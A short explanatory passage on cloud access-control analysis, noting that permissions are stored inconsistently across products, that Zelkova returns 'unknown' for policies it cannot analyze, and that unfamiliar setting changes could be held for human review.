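This takes much more work than checking a policy file, because every product stores permissions differently and some settings affect access without being labelled as permissions. Zelkova returns "unknown" when it can't analyze a policy. Similarly, the company's software could hold any change to an unfamiliar setting until someone who understands the setting has worked out who would gain access.
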